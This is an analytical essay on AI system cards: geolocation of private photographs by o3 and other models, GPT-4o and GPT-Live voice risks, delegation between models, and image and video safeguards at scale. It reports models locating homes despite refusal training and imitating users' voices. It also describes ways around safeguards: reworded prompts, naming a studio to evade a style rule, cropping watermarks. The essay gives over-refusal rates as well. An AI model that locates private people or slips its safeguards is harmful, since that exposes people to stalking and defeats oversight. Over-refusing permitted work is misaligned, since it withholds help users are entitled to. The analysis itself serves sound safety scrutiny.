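The seven reasoning models in the test averaged 11.61% precise guesses, about twice the human score. The average for all 13 models was about 9.4%. With three guesses per photograph, GPT-5 reached 22.03% and o3 reached 20.09%. Luo and colleagues reported only one human score, so the single-guess results are the fairer comparison. Chance could move o3's single-guess score of 14.7% by about three percentage points either way.

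GPT-4o's results show why a system card needs both an answer rate and an accuracy figure. Its median error of 400 metres was the smallest of all, but it answered only about one photograph in eight, and those were probably the easy ones. A reader who saw only the median would think GPT-4o the most dangerous model in the table, while one who saw only the share of precise locations would think it no better than an untrained person.

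Luo and colleagues also combined these measures into a single score, GLARE, which they expressed in bits of information. Each bit halves the area in which the photograph might lie, starting from all the land on Earth. The main part of the score is

answer rate × log₂(land area ÷ (π × median error × mean error)).

A smaller term adds at most one bit for the choice to answer or decline. On this formula, o3 scores 16.3 bits and the people score 13.1. The researchers multiplied these scores by 100 for publication. When o3 answered, the search area in the formula shrank to about 230 square kilometres, compared with about 16,000 when the people answered.

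However, a single score can be misleading. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores higher on GLARE than o4-mini because it answers far more often, but o4-mini located 12% of the photographs precisely and Maverick only 7.5%. The share of precise locations is more useful to someone worried about a stalker.

Homes were harder to locate than people in public places. The average share of precise locations fell by 11.1 percentage points from the lowest risk level to the middle one, and by another 2.8 points for pictures that showed both a home and a person. The overall average therefore somewhat overstates the danger to homes and understates the danger to people photographed elsewhere.

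### What search adds

In ChatGPT, o3 could use tools that it lacked in the main DoxBench test. Luo and colleagues tested the effect on 50 more Google Street View pictures, which showed people in private settings in several American cities. o3 precisely located 17 of them (34%) with web search and 8 (16%) without it. With so few pictures, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The researchers also retried about 30 of the photographs in ChatGPT with tools, choosing ones for which o3 had given no usable answer or had been more than 30 km out. It named the right neighbourhood for nine of them, up from one. Some of this improvement might have appeared without tools, since a model will usually do better on a second attempt at questions chosen because it failed them the first time.

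But o3 also gave an address for every one of those photographs, many of which showed homes. OpenAI says it trained its models to refuse requests for private information, so either the training didn't cover this kind of request or it didn't work well.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, ran a larger comparison using 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world. They removed famous landmarks and other pictures that gave the location away. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly, it got these shares of the photographs right:

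| GPT-5-mini | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 7.62% | 39.24% |
| With web search | 11.05% | 37.52% |

Search improved the model's accuracy at the neighbourhood level but not at the city level. This matters for privacy because a test that measured only city-level accuracy, as OpenAI's did in 2023, would have shown no benefit from search. Shi and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure to raise GPT-5-mini's accuracy within 1 km to 16.95%, so the direct results understate what the model can do. Gemini 3 Flash reached 25.71% with the same procedure.

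Both are smaller, cheaper models, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Most of the photographs came from older public collections that may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised the scores.

The choice of pictures also makes a large difference. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) used 300 street panoramas from some of the world's most populous cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 49% of them to within 1 km, far more than in either of the other studies. A panorama shows the street in every direction, so it is likely to include more signs and buildings than a selfie.

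Zhang and Cheng also noticed that models tended to do either very well or very badly. They suggested that success depends on finding one decisive clue, such as a station name. If so, average accuracy is little help in predicting how closely a model could locate a particular photograph someone might post, because the same model could miss one by hundreds of kilometres and find the exact street in the next.

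### The case for leaving it out

OpenAI gave no reason for the omission in its reply, as Tom's Hardware reported it. Someone defending the omission could argue that earlier models could already work out where a photo was taken, that the ability has good uses, that people can do it without AI, and that it falls in no tracked category. Each of these claims is at least partly true.

TechCrunch's comparison supports the claim about earlier models. According to Tom's Hardware, it found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released without o3's ability to reason with images, could sometimes outpace o3 and reached the same correct answer "more often than not". GPT-4o did worse on DoxBench, where o3 precisely located more than twice as many photographs, but mostly because GPT-4o gave so few answers. When Luo and colleagues changed the wording of the request, GPT-4o gave answers for 74% of the photographs it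 had previously left unanswered and precisely located 11.6% of that group.

Together with its original successes, this would bring GPT-4o to about 16% of all photographs, roughly level with o3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because o3 answered the plain question and might also have improved with different wording. Still, the tested version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, so much of the underlying ability probably existed months before o3. The older reasoning model o1 also did well in Zhang and Cheng's study, locating 68% of panoramas to within 1 km, though they tested it on only 38.

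This makes the omission harder to defend. If GPT-4o could already find neighbourhoods in 2024, then OpenAI's 2023 statement that its model mostly stopped at the city was out of date as a guide to its products before o3 arrived. OpenAI could have corrected it in the o3 card, which did report other abilities that GPT-4o already had, such as virology troubleshooting. o3 also made geolocation easier to use, because it gave a location for most photographs without a specially worded prompt.

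Zhang and Cheng list disaster response, rescue and navigation as good uses of photo geolocation, and OpenAI mentioned people searching for a place. These uses are strong reasons for a model not to refuse every question about a location, but weaker reasons for a system card to omit the capability, because a card can describe both benefits and dangers, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Biology has far greater benefits, and OpenAI still publishes what its models can do in that field.

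The benefits of photo geolocation are another reason to disclose it. A developer can't block the harmful requests without also blocking many good ones, so some risk will remain in the product. The people in the photographs, who may never have used ChatGPT, bear that risk.

People can locate photographs without AI. In 2019, according to a report in The Times that Luo and colleagues cite, a stalker found the address of the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka with the help of a reflection in her eyes. Luo and colleagues included 46 photographs with clues in reflections, and the reasoning models precisely located only 3.54% of them, so a determined person could still succeed where the models of 2025 usually failed. One reader objected beneath the Tom's Hardware article that Google's image search was already good at locating photographs, particularly of distinctive places.

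The people in the DoxBench comparison precisely located only 6% of the photographs of ordinary streets, even though they could search the web, while o3 managed 14.7% without searching. They may not have tried as hard as a stalker would, and the researchers didn't test experts, so this doesn't show that o3 beats a skilled investigator. But the danger comes mainly from people who lack the skill or patience to do the work themselves. OpenAI's High threshold for biology likewise concerns help for novices. Even the elaborate procedure that Shi and colleagues used cost only 12 to 17 cents per photograph.

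Photo geolocation falls in no tracked category, but neither does much of what the o3 card covers. In one test, a user with a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley, asks for something like a fairy tale, and OpenAI checks whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. Other tests cover sexual content, hallucinations and ungrounded inferences. OpenAI clearly thought that lesser harms belonged in the card. It also reported on geolocation in 2023, before the Preparedness Framework existed, so the tracked categories can't have been its reason for including the subject then.

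### When a capability is safety-relevant

The weaknesses in these arguments suggest a better test for less than catastrophic harms. A capability is safety-relevant if someone could use it to harm a person who hasn't agreed to the risk, and if it helps ordinary users substantially more than the tools they already have. A capability that meets this test belongs on the system card even if it also has good uses or a few experts could do the same thing.

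Photo geolocation easily meets the first condition. Shi and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that 2.7 million US residents aged 16 or over were stalked with technology in 2019. The figure covers every kind of technology, so it doesn't show how often stalkers use photographs, but it shows that many people have reason to hide where they are. DoxBench provides fairly good evidence for the second condition, at least for the kinds of photographs it contains.

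The test also excludes many capabilities. A model that gets better at reading menus or explaining charts may help its user a lot, but it gives the user little power over anyone else. GPT-4V's ability to name the city in a photo was a borderline case, since it could help someone find a person in hiding but would rarely reveal their exact address. OpenAI sensibly reported it anyway, because nobody outside the company could have known the ability's limits at the time.

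The second condition is hard to apply because a developer has to measure an ability before it knows how much help the ability gives. A developer that runs no test could claim it had nothing to report. For abilities with an obvious route to harm, the developer should therefore run the test and publish the result even when it is low. It should update the entry when a new model or tool makes the old description wrong.

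How much detail to include depends on who could act on it. Parents might reconsider posting pictures of their children outside the house, and a women's shelter might change its advice to residents, but they would need to know which precautions work. When Shi and colleagues removed the most revealing details from their photographs, the share that GPT-5-mini located within 1 km under their procedure fell only from 16.95% to 10.86%. Blurring a street sign will therefore often not be enough to hide where a photograph was taken. Replacing the details with misleading ones reduced the share to 2.48%.

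### The entry a card could have carried

OpenAI could have measured all this before releasing o3. DoxBench required a few researchers with phones, some travel and a good deal of careful labelling, which is a small effort beside the biology tests in the same card. If the figures from Luo and colleagues stand in for OpenAI's own, and X marks those that nobody has published, the entry could be as short as this:

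> o3 can locate many ordinary photographs without metadata. We tested it on photographs of people and homes in California. Without web search, it gave an address for 81% of them, with a median error of 5.5 km. It came within 1,850 feet of the true location for 15% of all the photographs, compared with 6% for untrained people. In a smaller test on other pictures, web search raised the share located within 1,850 feet from 16% to 34%. o3 refused X% of our requests to locate a private home and X% of harmless requests about landmarks and holiday photographs. GPT-4V, which we described in 2023, usually identified the city at best.

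The test photographs would have to be new, to avoid contamination. OpenAI would also need to test a model on the same photographs with and without search, because Luo and colleagues used different sets for their main test and their search test. A set that covered several countries would keep a model from gaining an advantage by guessing California.

The refusal figures would take more work to produce. The DoxBench answer rate does not distinguish between a model that refuses to give an address and one that cannot work it out, although only refusal is a safeguard. OpenAI would have to read or grade the answers to separate the two. It would also have to test ChatGPT as people use it, with tools on and all safeguards in place.

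A model that declined every question about a place would score badly on harmless requests, but scoring well on both harmless and risky requests may be difficult. When Luo and colleagues instructed models to protect private locations, the models refused too many harmless requests and still answered too many risky ones. Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, consistently labelled the photographs as safe.

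*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that models stopped giving locations when photographs carried a visible watermark stating that geolocation was not allowed. This protects only people who know they need such a notice, and anyone determined to find the location can try to crop the watermark out.

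## Voice: imitation, speaker identification and emotional reliance

OpenAI published its GPT-4o card in August 2024, between the GPT-4V and o3 cards. Its red teamers explored geolocation, among other subjects, but OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it had found no text or vision risks beyond those in its earlier cards. Most of its new safety testing concerned speech, and the card was its first full account of the risks of a model that speaks.

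### What a speech-to-speech model can do

ChatGPT's original voice mode used three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the text of the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that this was slow and lost information. The language model received only a transcript, which didn't record whether the speaker was a child, had a Scottish accent or was crying.

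OpenAI trained GPT-4o as one neural network on text, images and audio, and it answers speech in about a third of a second on average. Because it takes in and produces sound directly, it may be able to recognize a speaker, guess where they come from, copy a voice, sing or speak seductively. A text chatbot can do none of these things, so a developer won't find these abilities by repeating its text tests.

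OpenAI reused many text tests for GPT-4o by converting the prompts into speech with Voice Engine, its speech synthesizer. It usually scored only the words of the model's answers. It acknowledged that synthetic speech may lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping talk of real conversations. This is a serious limit because OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety training less reliable, though it gave no score for this effect.

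### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested early versions of the model, one exchange at a time. In the second, 30 people tested versions with some safeguards, using images as well as speech and holding longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested a version with improved safeguards that could also produce images. Only the fourth phase tested the product roughly as the public would use it, with 65 people talking to near-final versions in real time and showing them video through ChatGPT's iPhone app.

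OpenAI turned some of the findings into tests with scores. This table gives the main results for voice:

| Risk | Main safeguard | What OpenAI measured | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | A classifier that stops the audio | Share of meaningful deviations caught | 1.00 |
| Identifying a person by voice | Training to refuse | Correct refusals | 0.83 in an early version, 0.98 at release |
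| Refusing to identify a famous quotation | Training to answer | Correct answers | 0.70 early, 0.83 at release |
| Guessing a speaker's traits | Training to refuse or hedge | Correct responses | 0.60 early, 0.84 at release |
| Speaking forbidden content | Refusal training and a filter on transcripts | Safe answers | 0.95 in text, 0.93 in audio |

The card's best-known disclosure falls under the first risk. During testing, OpenAI observed "rare instances" in which GPT-4o unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's own. GPT-4o is autoregressive, which means it generates each piece of output from everything that came before. In a spoken conversation, that includes the user's voice, so the model probably continued in that voice instead of its own.

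OpenAI trained the model on answers in a few approved voices, recorded by actors. It also built a separate classifier that monitors the output as the model produces it, compares the speaker with the chosen voice, and cuts off the audio if they don't match. In testing, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the chosen voice, and about one alarm in 20 or 25 was false. The test clips included some in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt.

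These figures measure how well the safeguard works and reveal little about how well the model can imitate a voice. OpenAI didn't report how convincing the imitations were, how much speech the model needed to hear, or how often the "rare" cases occurred. Those facts would matter if someone found a way around the classifier, because OpenAI was concerned about fraud by impersonation. The perfect score is also hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't give a sample size.

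OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers by the sound of their voice, but to answer if the words identified the speaker. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln if an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse if a celebrity reads out a random sentence. The released version refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, but failed on 17% of those it should have answered. As with o3's scores for faces, neither figure shows whom the model could recognize if it did not refuse.

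OpenAI separated ungrounded inferences about a speaker, such as how intelligent they are, from traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as an accent. It trained GPT-4o to refuse to make ungrounded inferences and to hedge on plausible ones, with answers like "they sound like they have a British accent". But it combined both in one score of 0.84, so readers can't tell whether the remaining 16% were mostly insulting guesses about intelligence or mostly accents named too confidently. A capability test would also make sense for accents, since a model that can reliably identify where a speaker is from could help with surveillance.

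The model handled forbidden content almost as safely in speech as in text, and it behaved consistently across 27 English-speaking voices from many countries. OpenAI checked transcripts of the user's speech and the model's, and blocked erotic or violent requests because such material might be more harmful when spoken. A transcript filter will catch explicit words but not a threatening tone of voice when the words are innocent.

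OpenAI tested how well GPT-4o's voice could persuade people. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races and measured how much AI and human speech changed their political preferences. AI audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's effects had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the voice low risk for persuasion, a category it later dropped from its framework. It published no similar test for GPT-4o's successor.

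### From an observation to a score

Some early testers spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that a humanlike voice might encourage these attachments, which could comfort lonely people but might also damage their other relationships. OpenAI called this risk emotional reliance and promised more research, but had no measure of the risk.

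OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance in October 2025, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. It used language models to grade ChatGPT's answers and counted how often they avoided breaking its policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI built the test around cases its models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates didn't represent ordinary use.

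The score measures the model's answers rather than changes in the user, so it could miss someone who comes to rely on ChatGPT over months of conversations in which no single answer breaks a rule. In its GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI distinguishes offline tests, which use conversations close to the worst case, from online measurements, which can show how common a problem is among real users. A reader needs both to judge emotional reliance.

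By 2026 there was much more reason to want such measurements. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The cases are not specific to voice, and the reported links between long conversations and suicides don't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, noted that ChatGPT's voice mode was still using a model from the GPT-4o era when OpenAI replaced it in July.

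### The GPT-Live card

OpenAI's replacement for Advanced Voice Mode is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks, or stay silent while they think. The five-page *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users, and a smaller version for free users. It compares them with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of prompts. Higher scores mean safer answers.

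| Area | Real prompts: old model | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old model | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
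| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The real prompts came from users who had agreed to share their recordings. OpenAI made the synthetic prompts by writing requests based on its safety policies and converting them into speech. The score for illicit behaviour rose from 0.63 to 0.97 on the synthetic prompts, and it also rose on the real prompts, from 0.74. The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the real prompts but improved on the synthetic ones. It would be misleading to quote the rise to 0.97 beside the fall to 0.82 without saying that they come from different tests.

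The real prompts are probably a better guide to emotional reliance than the synthetic ones, because attachment tends to develop in long, ambiguous conversations. OpenAI explained that the real prompts often involve ambiguous situations, longer histories and users who keep pushing the model, while the synthetic prompts present clearer risks.

OpenAI called the fall slight and said it wasn't statistically significant, but if it is real, the failure rate rose by half, from 12% to 18%. OpenAI didn't give the number of prompts. If the two scores are from independent samples, a fall of this size would not be significant by the usual test with up to about 270 prompts. The result is therefore consistent with either no change or a considerably worse model.

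GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance is more surprising given the choice of prompts. OpenAI built the real set around cases in which the old models weren't giving ideal answers. Some of those answers probably fell short by chance, so even the old model might do better if asked again. This gives any new model an advantage, which may have inflated the gains on illicit behaviour.

GPT-Live-1.1, the next version, seems to have the same problem. OpenAI began releasing it on 15 October 2026, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026). *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, on the technology site kv.by, reported that OpenAI had found declines in four areas, including mental health and emotional reliance, and planned to investigate them. The article gave no scores, so the declines may be small, but two declines in a row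 are harder to attribute to chance than one.

The test on real prompts could also leave out the user's tone, which may be the best sign that someone is lonely or distressed. OpenAI wrote that it transcribes the recordings, generates the model's response and evaluates it, but didn't specify whether the model hears the recording or reads the transcript.

OpenAI said its monitoring allows it to measure how common safety problems are, and it promised longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance. It published no such measurement in the GPT-Live card. According to OpenAI, more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate messages, so even a rare problem could affect many people.

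The GPT-Live-1 system card gives no scores for the voice risks that OpenAI scored for GPT-4o in 2024, so readers can't tell whether the new model refuses to identify speakers more or less often than GPT-4o did. Red teamers tested the model without the product's filters, trying impersonation, speaker identification and voices that sound like a child's. OpenAI reported that the model complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, and that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes for other problems.

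Speech also creates a timing problem for safety filters. A chatbot can hold back a written paragraph while a filter checks it, but a person on a call hears each word almost as soon as the model produces it. OpenAI's system checks speech during the conversation, and can redirect the model, play a safety message or end the call. However, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate messages, which a server has to piece together from overlapping speech. The wording of the latest message, and even who said it, can change as more audio arrives. A filter that acts early may therefore be wrong about what was said, but waiting for more audio may let the user hear something harmful. A useful test would measure how many seconds of forbidden speech the user hears before the system intervenes.

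### When one model talks and another thinks

GPT-Live-1 handles the conversation but passes harder questions to another model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. While GPT-5.5 searches the web or reasons about the problem, GPT-Live-1 keeps talking, then reports the answer. Passing questions on makes the product far more capable. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 did substantially better than Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions.

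Suppose the voice model passes on a fraction *d* of harmful requests and answers the rest itself. If a fraction *v* of its own answers are harmful, and a fraction *r* of the answers that come back through the other model are harmful, the overall rate is

(1 − *d*) × *v* + *d* × *r*.

The background model's card may report how often it answers harmful typed requests, but that rate may differ from *r*. If *d* is one half, *v* is 2% and *r* is 1%, the overall rate is 1.5%. If *r* is instead 6% for requests that arrive through the voice model, the overall rate is 4%, although neither model has changed.

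Such a difference is plausible because the voice model might leave out a detail that would have made the other model refuse, or drop a warning when it reads the answer aloud. Information about the speaker's age could also be lost. GPT-Live-1 can detect that a speaker sounds about ten, but a text model that receives only the words can't, unless it also receives an indication of the speaker's age.

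OpenAI partly dealt with this by testing the voice model and GPT-5.5 together. It said the scores in the GPT-Live card show performance "with delegation, matching the deployment context", so the tables measure the overall rate directly, at least on difficult prompts in the areas they cover. OpenAI didn't report how often the voice model delegated or which version of GPT-5.5 it tested. The version matters because the product offers several reasoning settings, and the faster one uses a different version from the others.

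OpenAI assessed the voice models separately for severe risks. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that neither could plausibly reach the High threshold "when operating without delegation". For biology and cybersecurity work that the voice models delegate to a background model, OpenAI relied on that model's safeguards, and for biology it added monitors that can end a call. It ran no tests for AI self-improvement because the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This approach is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive capability tests, since adding a voice is unlikely to make GPT-5.5 much better at biology. But OpenAI reported no severe-risk test of a voice model and the background model together, so it is unclear whether the background model's refusals work as well on requests that a voice model has relayed.

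The pair of models also changes faster than its card. OpenAI said at launch that it would keep replacing the background model with newer ones. Less than four weeks later, Uberti and Malkani described a new ability to control the user's computer by voice and coordinate AI agents. In the July card, OpenAI had described the voice models as having little access to tools of their own and promised to reassess cybersecurity before enabling more tool access.

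In September OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who can choose the background model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra and another company's model as examples, and invites businesses to ask about custom voices. The announcement reports no safety tests of these combinations. Another company's model may have weaker safeguards than GPT-5.5, or none, so the assurance that delegated work inherits the background model's safeguards is much weaker here.

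A developer who chooses GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI suggests for simple tasks such as scheduling, can at least consult that model's own results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers jailbreaks over several turns, hallucinations, mental health and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads). These tests apply to Luna's part of the work. To test Luna together with GPT-Live-1, OpenAI could speak a set of harmful requests to GPT-Live-1, type the same requests directly to Luna, and publish both failure rates. It could include children's voices and repeat the test whenever it changes the default background model. OpenAI should state in the card which combinations it hasn't tested, so that developers know to test those themselves.

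### What Google publishes

Google's documents for its live voice models refer readers elsewhere for most safety information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card from March, gives several capability scores, including 95.9% on a test of reasoning about recordings and 36.1% on a harder test of following instructions through long spoken conversations. Google lists its safety policies and says it carried out red teaming, but gives no safety scores. It directs readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which Flash Live is based, for risks and safeguards.

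For severe risks, Google relied on tests of the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, which hadn't reached the critical levels in the company's safety framework. This reasoning is sound for scientific or hacking skills, where a weaker model is unlikely to do better than a stronger one. It doesn't work for voice imitation, because a model that is worse at biology can still be better at copying a voice.

According to Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, all audio from Flash Live carries SynthID, a watermark that people can't hear but software can detect. OpenAI added the same watermark to supported GPT-Live audio on 31 July 2026, about three weeks after GPT-Live's release. The watermark can help someone check a suspicious recording, but it gives little protection to a person being deceived during a phone call.

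In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) disclosed a fault closer to the one OpenAI had found in GPT-4o. During live translation, the model's voice may shift after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. Google lists this as a known limitation but doesn't say how often it happens. It also doesn't say whether the voice shifts only between stock voices, which would be a nuisance, or can shift into the voice of someone else on the call, which could mislead everyone listening.

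## Image and video features that spread after release

A developer measures a feature's failure rate before launch, often on a few thousand prompts. If the feature becomes very popular, people send it millions of requests, many of a kind the testers never tried. The number of failures grows with use, but the rate in the system card stays the same.

### How scale changes a failure rate

The expected number of harmful outputs is

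*V* × *s* × *f*,

where *V* is the number of requests, *s* is the share that would produce something harmful if nothing stopped them, and *f* is the share of those that get past the safeguards. A system card may give an estimate of *f*. The developer learns *V* and *s* only after release, and outsiders can rarely measure either.

OpenAI's video app Sora provides an example. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), an article from a law journal at the University of North Carolina, reports that the app had a million downloads in less than five days. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safeguards stopped 96.04% of the unsafe sexual videos that didn't use anyone's likeness, so *f* was 3.96%. Suppose that each download led to ten requests, and that one request in a thousand would have produced such a video. Both numbers are guesses for the sake of illustration. The expected number of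 these videos reaching users is then

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0396 ≈ 396.

The true number could be far lower or higher. OpenAI gave access by invitation at first, so some people who downloaded the app may not have been able to use it. But if the number of requests grew a hundredfold, the same assumptions would give nearly 40,000 unsafe videos, and the score in the card would not change.

The number of false alarms grows as well. In the same test, the safeguards blocked 3.8% of harmless videos. At that rate, they would block about 380,000 of the 9.99 million harmless requests in the example, nearly a thousand for every unsafe video that got through. This estimate is probably too high, because the harmless cases in a safety test tend to resemble unsafe requests more than ordinary requests do. Even so, a developer with a popular product will hear from many more people whose harmless requests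 it blocked than from people harmed by a video, which gives it a reason to loosen the filters.

Mass use also exposes faults too rare to show up in a test. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 prompts, but ten million requests would produce it about 100 times.

The three quantities also influence one another. A popular joke raises *V*, a cruel joke that people copy raises *s*, and a trick for evading the filters raises *f* once users share it. The formula weights every output equally, whether it stays on one phone or reaches a million people on social media.

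### GPT-4o and the Studio Ghibli craze

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to make and edit pictures. ChatGPT had previously used the separate DALL·E models for this. The feature could transform uploaded photographs, produce pictures that pass for photographs, and draw readable text and diagrams. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) warned that, without safeguards, it could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or provide schematics for weapons.

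OpenAI tested the safety stack on prompts from three sources: human red teamers, an automated system that wrote prompts to probe each policy, and "real-world scenarios". It ran each test twice. In the first run, only the filters on prompts and finished pictures could stop a request. In the second, the chat model could also decline to call the image tool. This table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates:

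| Source of prompts | Unsafe: filters only | Unsafe: with chat model refusals | Wrongly refused: filters only | Wrongly refused: with chat model refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

OpenAI disclosed that, on the red teamers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse cut unsafe results by 1.6 percentage points but raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points.

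The real-world scenarios have the highest unsafe rate, 6.8%, which is surprising because nobody wrote them to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI said they covered different safety categories and represented the "actual distribution encountered in production". If that means a sample of all requests, about one ordinary request in 15 led to a picture that broke the rules. If OpenAI sampled only requests on risky subjects, the overall rate is 6.8% multiplied by the share of requests on those subjects. The second reading is much more plausible, but the two imply very different numbers of unsafe pictures once millions of people use the feature.

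OpenAI did not allow users to edit photographs of real children at launch. To enforce this, it built a classifier that sorts uploaded pictures into realistic adults, realistic children and everything else. On a set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier identified 97% of the pictures of children, and about one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. With a 97% detection rate, it would miss about 30,000 of every million photographs of children that people uploaded. Most of those would probably come from parents with innocent requests, and other filters would still check for sexual content.

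In the days after the release, users filled social media with snapshots and well-known memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Family photographs soon made up a large part of what people uploaded.

OpenAI had foreseen the dispute over style, but not the form it took. In the addendum, it acknowledged that the model could imitate some artists' work when a prompt included their names, and that this worried the creative community. It responded with what it called a conservative approach, in which the system would refuse to make a picture in the style of a living artist. Read literally, the rule covers Miyazaki but not his studio, so a user could ask for much the same look by naming the studio instead. In the addendum, OpenAI neither mentioned studios nor reported how often the refusal worked.

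Failure rates count only outputs that break the developer's own rules, so they miss the effects of permitted outputs that spread widely. One imitation of a studio's style has little effect, but millions may change how people value the original or what illustrators can charge. To prepare readers for these effects, a system card has to describe what the developer will permit as well as what it will block.

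OpenAI did report one effect of permitted pictures. When a prompt for a picture of one person didn't specify gender, 79% of the people in GPT-4o's pictures were men, compared with 86% for DALL·E 3. For 54% of these prompts, all 20 attempts produced the same gender. The share of people classed as white fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with GPT-4o. These defaults affect ordinary requests, so they spread in proportion to use, whereas a filter failure matters only when someone asks for something harmful.

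OpenAI also announced a looser policy on public figures in the addendum. It had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting them at all, but GPT-4o could now draw adult public figures, subject to the rules on sexual, violent, hateful and illicit material, and those who objected could opt out. OpenAI said this would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, argued that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*.

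There is a good case for allowing a cartoon of a president without the president's permission. But an opt-out protects only people who know they need it, and "public figure" can include someone who became briefly famous against their will. The policy change was public, but the addendum has no separate score for pictures of public figures, so readers cannot see how the change affected safety.

### Sora 2: a rule on likeness without a score

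OpenAI set stricter rules for Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025. The model makes realistic video with matching sound, and its app let people share the results in a social feed. The system card listed the use of a person's likeness without consent as a main risk. At launch, OpenAI said it would not support text-to-video generation of public figures and would block videos of any other real person who had not consented through a feature called cameo. It also restricted uploads of realistic photographs of people and of any video.

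To test the safeguards, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a helpful-only version of the model and measured how much of the unsafe video the filters caught. The test was demanding because the filters had to work without the model's refusals. Depending on the category, they caught between 95.10% (violence and gore) and 99.70% (self-harm) of unsafe video, including 98.40% of sexual content that used someone's likeness.

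None of the six categories in the table measured how often Sora showed a real person who hadn't consented. Red teamers tested the use of people's likenesses, and OpenAI said their work led to changes in the filters, but it published no score for the consent rule. A fake video of an actor endorsing a product could pass every test in the table because it contains no nudity, gore or extremism.

Within three weeks, the main complaints about Sora were about its use of people's likenesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Sora rules after offensive Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes surfaced* describes a user-made clip of King making monkey noises at a lectern. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that King's daughter Bernice objected to the videos. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions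 of him.

OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Estate representatives could now ask OpenAI to exclude a person.

The appeal to free speech suggests that OpenAI had deliberately allowed historical figures. Yet the card stated without exception that Sora would not generate public figures from text, and King was a public figure, so a careful reader would have expected the system to block him. The card should have been clearer about this from the first day.

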